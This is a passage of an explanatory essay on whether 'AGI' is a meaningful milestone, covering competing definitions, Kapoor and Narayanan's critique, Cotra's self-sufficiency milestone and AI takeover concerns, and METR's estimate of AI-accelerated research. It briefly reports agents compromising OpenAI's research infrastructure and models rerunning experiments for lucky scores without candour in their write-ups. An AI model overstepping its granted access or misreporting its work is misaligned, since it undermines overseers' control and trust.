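The vagueness would matter much less if AI had improved evenly. Toner asks readers to imagine AI progressing smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. Such an AI would reach human level in everything at roughly the same time, so it would also meet the differently worded definitions from OpenAI, Chollet and Hassabis at roughly the same time.

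The dates diverge because AI abilities are jagged. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the systems of early 2026 knew more languages than any person and could complete coding tasks of several hours at an expert level. Yet they were worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Newer models may close that gap. But as long as some abilities arrive years before others, AI will meet definitions that stress the early ones years before it meets definitions that stress the late ones.

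Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts this mathematically. Each task has an environment and a scoring rule, and a system gets an expected score on it within a fixed budget of computing power, time and other resources. Its generality is its average score, with each task weighted by how often it comes up:

generality = (frequency of task 1 × score on task 1) + (frequency of task 2 × score on task 2) + …

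The result depends on the frequencies, and nothing in the system determines what they should be. This matters more for a jagged system than for an even one, as an invented example with two kinds of task shows.

| | Score on short tasks | Score on long projects | Average if 90% of tasks are short | Average if 90% are long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even worker | 85 | 80 | 84.5 | 80.5 |
| Jagged machine | 95 | 40 | 89.5 | 45.5 |

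If the pass mark is 80, the worker passes on both mixes of tasks. The machine beats the worker on the first mix but fails badly on the second. So two people who accept every score in the table but weight the tasks differently will agree that the worker passes and disagree about whether the machine does.

Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are "not false but undefined" until someone specifies the tasks and resources. That seems right, but it is also true of many ordinary words. A person fit enough to run a marathon may not be fit enough to lift a piano, yet doctors still find the word "fit" useful and can resolve the ambiguity by saying what the person must be fit for.

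The paper also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake or missing a case. The proof is in the style of Rice's theorem, under which no program can answer a non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every possible program. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the same limit applies to checking whether programs sort lists correctly, and engineers can still prove that a particular sorting program works.

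Majumdar's better objection to the phrase "human-level", much like Rebecca Johnson's, is that there is no standard human to compare a machine with. Defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem doesn't help, because no algorithm can solve every problem. If the definition covers only some problems, whether a machine qualifies depends on which problems are chosen.

### Getting close to a real place

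Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared the situation in June 2026 to driving to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a good enough destination for someone leaving Chicago, since San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose all lie in much the same direction. Near the end of the trip, the driver has to know which city the passengers want, and people who had agreed until then may start to argue.

So far this is much like Toner's cloud, but it suggests a different lesson. The passengers may disagree about which bridge or exit counted as arriving, but once they are in the middle of San Francisco, they are in the Bay Area wherever anyone draws its border. Toner expects it to be clear in ten years that AGI was never a specific milestone. She may well be right, but AGI can be real without a sharp boundary, just as the Bay Area is. A machine that could learn any job as quickly as a person, and then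 do it better, would meet nearly every definition of AGI except those that require consciousness.

Her argument is therefore strongest for the period when systems meet some definitions and not others. The confusion will be a nuisance if that period lasts two years, but if it lasts thirty, people will need other words in the meantime.

The dispute may also end without anyone being able to say when AGI arrived. Andrew Conner compared AGI to the industrial revolution in correspondence that the blogger Milan published soon after Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI. Conner imagined people in the 19th century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines became far better than people at digging holes and bending metal. A dishwasher is about as good as a person but saves time, while making clothes still takes a lot of human work. Conner thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook people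 at mechanical tasks in general. He thinks it will be meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly everyone at nearly everything, though we may not notice when that becomes true.

### A dispute that evidence may not end

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts." *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) explains these as concepts whose proper application competent practitioners continue to dispute. Democracy is a standard example. Two people can know the same facts about a country's elections and courts and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about free elections and the other about equal influence. Calling a country a democracy also praises it, so neither side wants to give up the word.

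Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this idea to AGI. "Intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. It expresses approval, it has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and people who use it one way know that others dispute that use. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls definitions of intelligence "thick evaluative concepts", which both describe and judge, as the word "cruel" does. If this is right, more evidence about what AI can do will not by itself end the dispute. Aguilera Briones cites the reaction to Microsoft's 2023 "Sparks" paper. People largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

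Aguilera Briones then used several families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, on psychological testing and on learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The author chose and scored the definitions working alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so some of the verdicts may be out of date. But the exercise shows how people can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

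The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, particularly the one requiring rival parties to recognise a shared example. The human mind is an obvious candidate, though Majumdar would object that it isn't a single standard. A bigger difference from democracy is that AI keeps improving. Evidence may never show which definition of AGI is best, but the choice could become unimportant if one system eventually satisfies them all.

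### When companies use the word and when they drop it

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has repeatedly criticized the term. According to *Artificial General Intelligence* in The Enlightened Spectator, he called it "a very sloppy term" and then, by summer 2025, "not a super-useful term". Windows Central reported that he also said on the Big Technology Podcast that "we never defined that". OpenAI's charter had defined AGI in 2018, so he may have meant that the field never settled on a definition. By September 2026 he was calling it an irrelevant marketing term.

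Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also said he dislikes the term AGI, according to an article on the industry's changing mood (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, used to lead colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!", according to the same article.

Some observers suspect that companies drop the term when it becomes inconvenient. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* sarcastically suggested that the reason is that current technology could never produce AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, think the term's vagueness helps the companies, because definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of those trying to build it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the ambiguity damages research but benefits investors and corporations because it keeps the promise of AGI open-ended.

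Events in 2026 fit this suspicion fairly well. After Altman had played down the term for a year or more, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of a new model. Siegler found this flippant and thought OpenAI was largely to blame for making the word so loaded.

Altman's remarks also have a more innocent explanation. If AI systems entered Toner's cloud in these years, an honest executive would have found the term less useful too. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and people may have had both reasons. A speaker's motives don't determine whether the term is useful, and Toner, who had no model to sell, reached much the same conclusion as Altman.

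Milan's observation counts against both of them: people now routinely say that AGI is poorly specified and then discuss when it will arrive. Either they are being careless or the word still conveys something to their listeners.

### Milestones to use instead

Toner finds that people use "AGI" for two main purposes. One is to say that AI still has a long way to go, and for that she suggests "superintelligence" or simply "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". The other is to predict a point after which things will be very different. Here she recommends naming the event and explaining why it matters, and offers four options:

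- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid run of AI systems building better ones
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need humans for energy, chips or anything else
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

Human-like adaptability has almost the same problem as AGI. It also has to be measured against humans, and it is close to Chollet's definition, which Toner herself lists among the conflicting definitions of AGI. Consciousness is a worse criterion because there is no agreed test for it.

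Automated research is easier to check, since a company can record which work its staff still do, but "fully" automated is hard to define. Siegler reported that OpenAI's Aidan Clark said at Astra's launch that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising its training. Siegler thought that, if such work accelerated, it would arguably matter far more than any AGI declaration. But supervising training is only part of research. If AI ran every experiment at a laboratory while a few people decided which projects got computing power, people would disagree about whether its research was fully automated.

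Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and risk, described a self-sufficiency milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. The milestone is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch new chips. Cotra thought such a system might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

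She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. The definition deliberately depends on what people have built as well as on what the AI could do. A model able to run a power station does not count if there are no robots to do the repairs.

Cotra admits that there will probably be an ambiguous period. AIs might do most of the research and robots much of the physical work, while a few people still did some tasks and nobody knew whether they could be replaced. Nobody can run the decisive test either. Still, more information about mines, chip factories and robots would help people who agree on what self-sufficiency means judge whether an AI population had reached it, while it would not help two people who meant different things by "AGI".

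Self-sufficiency is therefore the clearest of the four milestones, but it would be unwise to wait for it before taking precautions. As Cotra points out, AI systems might take control while they still need people for physical work.

"Superintelligence" may lose its usefulness in the same way as "AGI". Toner accepts that it is another fuzzy cloud and recommends it only because superintelligence is still far away. One reader replied to her essay that misleading definitions were already appearing. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 were beyond almost every human mathematician, so AI may soon meet some definitions of superintelligence while remaining far from meeting others.

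### Drawing a line by agreement

The best reply to Toner is that a vague word can be useful once people agree where to draw the line. People mature gradually and unevenly, and a 16-year-old may be taller than her parents but bad at managing money. No particular biological change marks an 18th birthday, but many countries count people as adults from that day, and the word "adult" works well enough in courts and hospitals. Researchers could draw a similar line for AGI by choosing a set of tasks and a pass mark. Google DeepMind's levels already provide the pass marks, but not the tasks.

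This reply shows that vagueness alone is no reason to abandon a word. But it is easier to agree on a line for "adult", partly because age is a single number that rises at the same rate for everyone. Moving the line from 18 to 19 would affect only 18-year-olds, and each of them for only a year. AI's abilities are uneven, so two equally reasonable definitions of AGI could be met many years apart.

Parliaments also have the authority to decide who is an adult, but nobody has the authority to decide what counts as AGI. Several of the organisations offering definitions would profit from a particular answer. Aguilera Briones therefore wants any proposed definition to come with an audit of who wrote it, who has a financial interest in it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it.

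Even the word "adult" has different thresholds for different purposes. Americans can vote at 18 but cannot buy alcohol until they are 21, because legislators had different concerns in each case. People would probably also want different thresholds for AGI when comparing models, planning for job losses and judging danger. Each threshold could be clear, but anyone who read that a system was "AGI" would still have to find out which one the writer meant.

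## The case that AGI was never a threshold that mattered

In May 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists then at Princeton University, argued that very little would change on the day a machine became AGI, even if everyone agreed on the definition. Their essay, "AGI is not a milestone", appeared in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had just released o3, Tyler Cowen had called it AGI, and sceptics were replying that nobody agrees what AGI means. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that the definition was disputed but thought this reply missed the point. If AGI is so momentous, they asked, shouldn't it be obvious when somebody has built it?

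They didn't think it was crazy to call o3 AGI. The model had learned to search the web and use other tools while reasoning, and they imagined a much more competent system with the same design. Although language models play chess badly, this system would be superhuman at it because it could download and run a chess program. It might well satisfy some definitions of AGI, but they expected it to fail at many real-world tasks and to learn nothing from experience unless its developer retrained it. They also expected companies to have enormous incentives to declare such a system AGI, since promises of AGI may be supporting their valuations. Jensen Huang's post about Astra, sixteen months later, fits that expectation well.

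### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no particular level of AI ability has special significance, so there is no moment when AGI observably arrives, and reaching any given level has no immediate effect on the world. Many people treat AGI as the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb, as a single goal that changes everything once someone reaches it. Kapoor and Narayanan think the bomb deserved this treatment because its explosion left no doubt that it had worked, and because it had immediate effects, helping to end the Second World War quickly and then reordering world politics.

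The first half of this argument has held up. Greg Brockman knew Astra far better than most people, yet even he could not say for certain which model crosses most people's threshold for AGI. By contrast, nobody who watched the first atomic test in 1945 had to guess whether the bomb had gone off. Some Americans have called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI", but Kapoor and Narayanan object that a government running one could not tell when it had succeeded or how much more it needed to spend.

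### Three kinds of definition

Kapoor and Narayanan sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each. The first kind, which includes the definition in OpenAI's charter, is based on a system's effect on the world. They accept that a machine that outperformed people at most valuable work would unquestionably matter, but they call it a category error to test for this in a laboratory. Whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what society has built around it and what people allow it to do. However able an AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job if nobody will let it run large experiments on patients. Laboratories also cannot reproduce the complexity of real workplaces, so people would find out that a system could do most jobs only after trying it in most jobs.

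The medical example proves less than they suggest. A surgeon who loses her licence can no longer operate, but she is just as skilled, and it makes sense to ask what an AI could do if people let it. Their point about evidence is better. Samples of real work, such as those in OpenAI's GDPval test, give some idea in advance of how well a system would perform, but they leave out colleagues, missing files and clients who change their minds.

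The second kind of definition concerns how a system works internally, that is, whether it really understands cause and effect, plans, and picks up skills as people do. This is hard to observe, so researchers test behaviour instead, as in the Turing test, and then someone builds a machine that passes without working in the way they had hoped. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI will probably transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect. Anyone who cares mainly about AI's effects can therefore reasonably set these definitions aside, though that will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether machines think.

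The third and most common kind of definition relies on behaviour in controlled tests. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A developer can optimise a system to pass such a test and still have one that is of little use outside the exam.

They trace all three flaws to the same source. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have on the world, but they have to define it by properties of the machine, which are only loosely connected to those effects. On this view, the many definitions that Helen Toner complained about result from this problem. Even if a committee settled on one of them, it would be of little use for predicting what happens next.

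Past forecasts give some support to the idea that AI's capabilities and its social effects are only loosely connected. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he thought AI would be like in 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his predictions about social effects mostly wrong in direction, which he conceded to one of them on a podcast. They also point out that many people expected AI to disrupt elections, which did not happen, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers.

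### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI need not be a turning point at which people lose control, because a system's capability is different from its power. Capability is how well the system solves the tasks people set it, and is a property of the system. Power is the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people connect the system to. They say Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" mixes the two. It starts with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, then adds things like ordering materials and directing experiments, which a machine can do only if someone gives it the access.

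So however capable AI becomes, they argue, people can choose to keep it as a tool under human oversight. They expect businesses to want that oversight for their own sake, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they want regulators to require it where businesses don't. They see no reason for this to change when a system reaches a level somebody has labelled AGI.

The distinction is useful, but the two are less separate in practice, because a capable enough system can obtain access that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use AI, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. The shutdown supports Kapoor and Narayanan because people could still turn the service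 off, but the break-in counts against them because the agents' skill had increased their power without anyone deciding that it should. When OpenAI restricted Astra further in August, its researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models within about a week, so limiting what one system could do had little effect on the total amount of work the models did.

None of this makes AGI the critical point. The skill that mattered in July was breaking into computer systems, and a model could have that skill without being able to plan a school timetable.

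### Why they expect slow effects

The essay's argument rests mostly on how slowly technologies spread. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread after the main technical advances, because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to write new rules. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same of AI. They note that even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because that growth lasted for decades.

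They apply this first to the fear that a system meeting OpenAI's charter definition would suddenly put most people out of work. As machines make a task cheap, they argue, the task loses much of its economic value and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. If AI translated every document for almost nothing, translation would soon stop being a large part of "economically valuable work", and the definition would refer to a different set of jobs. This reply holds only if there is always other work at which people are better, or at least cheaper. It fails if a machine could learn each new job as fast as the people moving into it.

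Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about rivalry between countries. Many people in Washington believe that whichever of the United States and China builds AGI first will dominate the world. Kapoor and Narayanan think this unlikely, because hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build AI and the knowledge soon crosses borders. In May 2025 they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind, a gap that matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries gain more from using a general-purpose technology well than from inventing it. On that measure China was further behind, since it had adopted less cloud computing and trained fewer workers to use such tools.

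They say AGI might eventually raise economic growth to something like 10% a year, but only if people also remove the obstacles to growth. They also expect the slowest sectors to hold back the rest. They write that if steam power had been enough to start an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one.

They conclude that a declaration of AGI is "not actionable" because it gives a business no reason to change its plans and does not tell a government which safety measures to take. This seems right about the September 2026 declarations, except where a contract or law uses the word. A hospital manager who read Huang's post would have learned nothing about whether Astra could safely draft discharge letters. She would have had to run a trial on discharge letters, which she could have done whatever Huang called the model.

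The forecast that AI's effects will take decades is much less secure than the advice. Earlier technologies needed new wires, new factories and expensive machines on every desk, whereas AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. That removes one source of delay, but not the ones Kapoor and Narayanan stress, which are retraining, liability and regulation. AI's measured effects on jobs and output are also still small compared with its gains on tests.

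### What they had changed by November 2026

In April 2025 the two had named their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some readers mistakenly took "normal" to mean that AI was unimportant. The two had also counted electricity and the internet as normal, and meant only that AI is a technology that people shape and adopt, not a new species.

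Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in stronger terms in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announce STABL, a non-profit research organisation, and call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" whose abilities they expect to keep improving quickly. They place themselves between two groups. One, in which they include many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics, believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

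Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan mostly argued like the sceptic. Kapoor and colleagues now say that after finding the bottleneck, the next step is to ask whether testing could be made faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

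They still hold their central claim, that the pace of social change will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI. But the four theses that sum up their view include no timescale, whereas the May 2025 essay gave one of decades.

The largest shift concerns AI that improves AI. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development", because benefits and harms arise when someone deploys a system. They thought this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. Fourteen months later, measuring progress towards self-improvement came first on the new organisation's research agenda.

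### Critics of AGI as a goal

Other critics object to AGI as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six traps: the illusion of consensus, supercharging bad science, presuming value-neutrality, the goal lottery, generality debt and normalized exclusion. Some concern how a research field chooses its aims and whom it leaves out. Two bear directly on announcements that someone has reached AGI.

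The illusion of consensus is the false impression that people who use the same word share a goal. When a company announces AGI, its audience may assume it has reached a goal the whole field shared, although many researchers were working on something else or thought the goal was a bad one. This problem goes further than Toner's complaint, in which three speakers misunderstand each other about what the machine is, because here people also misunderstand each other's goals.

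In "Supercharging bad science," Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who blur the line between exploring and confirming. Exploring means forming an idea from results, while confirming means stating the idea first and then running a test that could prove it wrong. AGI declarations are nearly always exploratory. Brockman pointed to Astra's skill with a computer screen after the model had shown it, and he had not said beforehand which result would have counted against him. A company could fix this fairly simply by publishing its criteria before it trains the model.

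The goal lottery is the idea that a goal can win because of money, luck or circumstance rather than because it has the most scientific or social merit. Hanna and Bender are much blunter about the money. They call claims of AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract, and a way for executives to avoid accountability while collecting billions in private investment and public spending. They quote the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said that AGI would solve climate change, so people need not worry about AI's own emissions. They also link the promise of AGI to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They want anyone who hears about AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker is trying to hide.

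Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the complaint back to the 1950s. In her account, John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would make a mixed set of research problems appeal to a funder, and "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use.

Schmidt's remark is a good example of what worries them, because it excuses an existing harm by appealing to a machine that does not exist. But the criticism has limits as an argument about the technology. McCarthy's label may have been marketing, but the field still produced working systems. Hanna and Bender also described chatbots in 2025 as proficient only at predicting words, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics those systems' successors produced in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger, because it holds even if every AI company is sincere and its systems do everything it claims.

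### The one customer that needs no persuading

Their account of diffusion describes how a technology spreads from its developer to hospitals, banks and schools. AI research is different because the developer is also the customer. If AI can do a large part of that research, developers can use each model to help build a better one, and slow adoption elsewhere doesn't limit the pace. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. People in the field now call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

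The prospect of self-improving AI is the best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, who anticipated it. In their AI Snake Oil essay, they gave two reasons for doubt. Even if AI methods improved faster, their diffusion would still happen at human speed, and research has its own bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing power, the need to gather real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They also conceded that they could be wrong, that self-improvement might cause sudden changes, and that the world needs early warning of it. They objected only to calling this danger AGI, because a system might be AGI without being close to self-improvement, or close to self-improvement without being AGI.

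The strength of that last point depends on how AGI is defined. Demis Hassabis requires all the cognitive abilities people have, which would include the ability to do AI research, so a system that met his standard could at least contribute to that research. A system that only matched the median adult at most tasks could not, because the median adult is not a machine-learning researcher. A system that was brilliant at training other machines but hopeless at everything else might start the process without being AGI by anyone's definition, so the threshold that might matter is the ability to do AI research.

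Diffusion inside the laboratories has not taken decades. At the start of 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median member was using more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time until June, but by August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

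### How much AI speeds up AI research

Hours of running time are a poor guide to progress, as OpenAI admits. The most thorough outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

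METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

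In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) discusses those redactions alongside Anthropic's stock-market flotation later the same month, at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. The programmer Simon Willison was suspicious when OpenAI published two pieces about RSI in one day in September: "I think it's their new AGI," he wrote (Willison, 2026). The commercial motive is real, but METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

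A doubling may sound modest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, thinks it implies something much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that AI improves through better methods as well as through more computing power. Suppose that each used to contribute half of the progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Better methods then have to supply all of the extra progress:

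old pace: 0.5 from methods + 0.5 from computing power = 1

new pace: 1.5 from methods + 0.5 from computing power = 2

Methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, and progress in methods rises with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same. Tripling the rate of progress therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range at this step is four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because the easy ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

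She calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the starting figure. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives methods improving 1.8 times as fast and labour multiplied by a little over three. A tenfold gain is also hard to reach while people still do part of the work at their old speed. If AI made 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster but did not speed up the other 20, the project would take 28 hours, less than a fourfold gain. For a tenfold gain, the work that AI does not speed up could be at most a tenth of the total.

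Direct tests suggest that much research still depends on people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gains after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither was candid about this in its write-up. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even with the text of the paper.

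Kapoor and colleagues report a similar result from their own tests of open-ended research, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and those whose results are not. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer figures from the company. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

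These findings are compatible with METR's. Much of AI research is writing code, fixing infrastructure and watching experiments run, and a laboratory can go considerably faster if machines do more of that while people choose what to try. The benchmarks behind the 1.9 figure are also mostly well-specified tasks, where AI improves fastest. Epoch AI tested older models than Anthropic's staff were using by October, so the gap in open-ended research may already be smaller.

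Kapoor and Narayanan were therefore right that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, but too relaxed in 2025 about how fast AI might improve. Their remark about observability also applies to the better threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while the company had just told investors that it "may imminently" do so. Either could be right, because METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 extends both below and above the threshold.

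## The case that the missing abilities are what count

Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan, who think it hardly matters whether a system counts as AGI, other researchers think it matters a great deal and that no system counts yet. Gary Marcus thinks language models will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised but that AGI could, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Even Demis Hassabis, who runs one of the largest AI laboratories, says today's models are far from AGI and warns against using the term for marketing, as heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported. Google DeepMind was more hopeful in September 2026, about two weeks after Greg Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported only that the company called AGI close.

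Both men accept that the models are impressive. But they argue that the models lack a few abilities, and that a system without those abilities is not general, however well it does everything else.

### Two learners with the same score

François Chollet's concept of skill-acquisition efficiency is the most precise version of this view. Chollet judges a system by how efficiently it learns something new, and disregards skill that a developer can produce by adding training data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applies the same standard to any skill a person can acquire.

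Suppose two players each win 60% of their games at a new card game, one after playing 30 games and the other after 300,000. Then a rule changes. The first player adjusts within an evening, while the second, who relied on remembered positions, needs another 50,000 games. By Chollet's measure the first player is far more intelligent, although their win rates didn't show it.

The comparison is fair only if both players started with the same knowledge. If the first had played bridge for twenty years, 30 games would greatly understate her experience, so Chollet also accounts for what a learner knows at the start. This makes it hard to compare people with language models, because an adult comes to a new game with a brain shaped by evolution and decades of daily life, while a model has been trained on much of the internet.

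This gap has closed on small, unfamiliar games. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. At the launch, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who saw a step change in how efficiently a model learns. But according to R&D World, the foundation cautioned that the games are bounded and deterministic. The definition is broader, covering *any* skill a person can learn.

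### Learning that lasts

Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain". It can search the internet, but it does not retain what it finds. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, and then normally freezes them. When the model works on a task, it relies on those weights and on the text it has been given, such as instructions, files and earlier messages, but the weights do not change. A model that has prepared a thousand tax returns is therefore no better at them than when it started, unless someone retrains it or the software around it saves notes. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning.

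The ability to keep learning after training matters because people learn much of their job after they are hired. A new bookkeeper has to ask where the invoices go. By her second year, she knows which supplier tends to bill twice and which manager never reads past the first page. General training could not have taught her this, because the knowledge exists only in that firm.

The usual workaround is to have the model write notes and read them at the start of the next session. Brockman said he did not mind how a system learns as long as it behaves as if it learns. That is reasonable for facts, since a note about a supplier works as well as a memory. It is less convincing for skills such as an editor's ear for a bad sentence, which the editor could not fully write down. Notes can also lose useful information within a single task. Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept only its own notes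 than when the harness preserved its reasoning. Better harnesses have reduced the effects of this limitation but have not removed it.

### Small errors in long tasks

Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that AI systems do extremely well until they fail, often unexpectedly. We can usually assume that a person who is good at one kind of problem will be good at similar ones, but we can't safely assume this about AI. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total. Every model tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

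Occasional errors matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong:

99% reliable at each step: 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of jobs succeed

99.9% reliable at each step: 0.999^100 ≈ 90% of jobs succeed

An improvement barely visible on a short test can therefore turn a system that usually fails at long jobs into one that usually succeeds. The calculation assumes nobody corrects mistakes along the way. A worker who notices her own errors can be careless at individual steps and still finish the job. This is why Quattrociocchi and colleagues put so much weight on error correction, complaining in early 2026 that models still depended on people to set up their tasks, evaluate the results and correct them.

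The kiwi problems are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026, which are much better at mathematics. The complaint about long tasks has held up better, although the systems are improving at them. By November, OpenAI's agents could finish just under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. AGI Society lists Astra's scores on two tests of agents as 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Few managers would leave a worker with that record alone for a week, though the tests are hard and many people would also fail them.

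### Judgement without a checker

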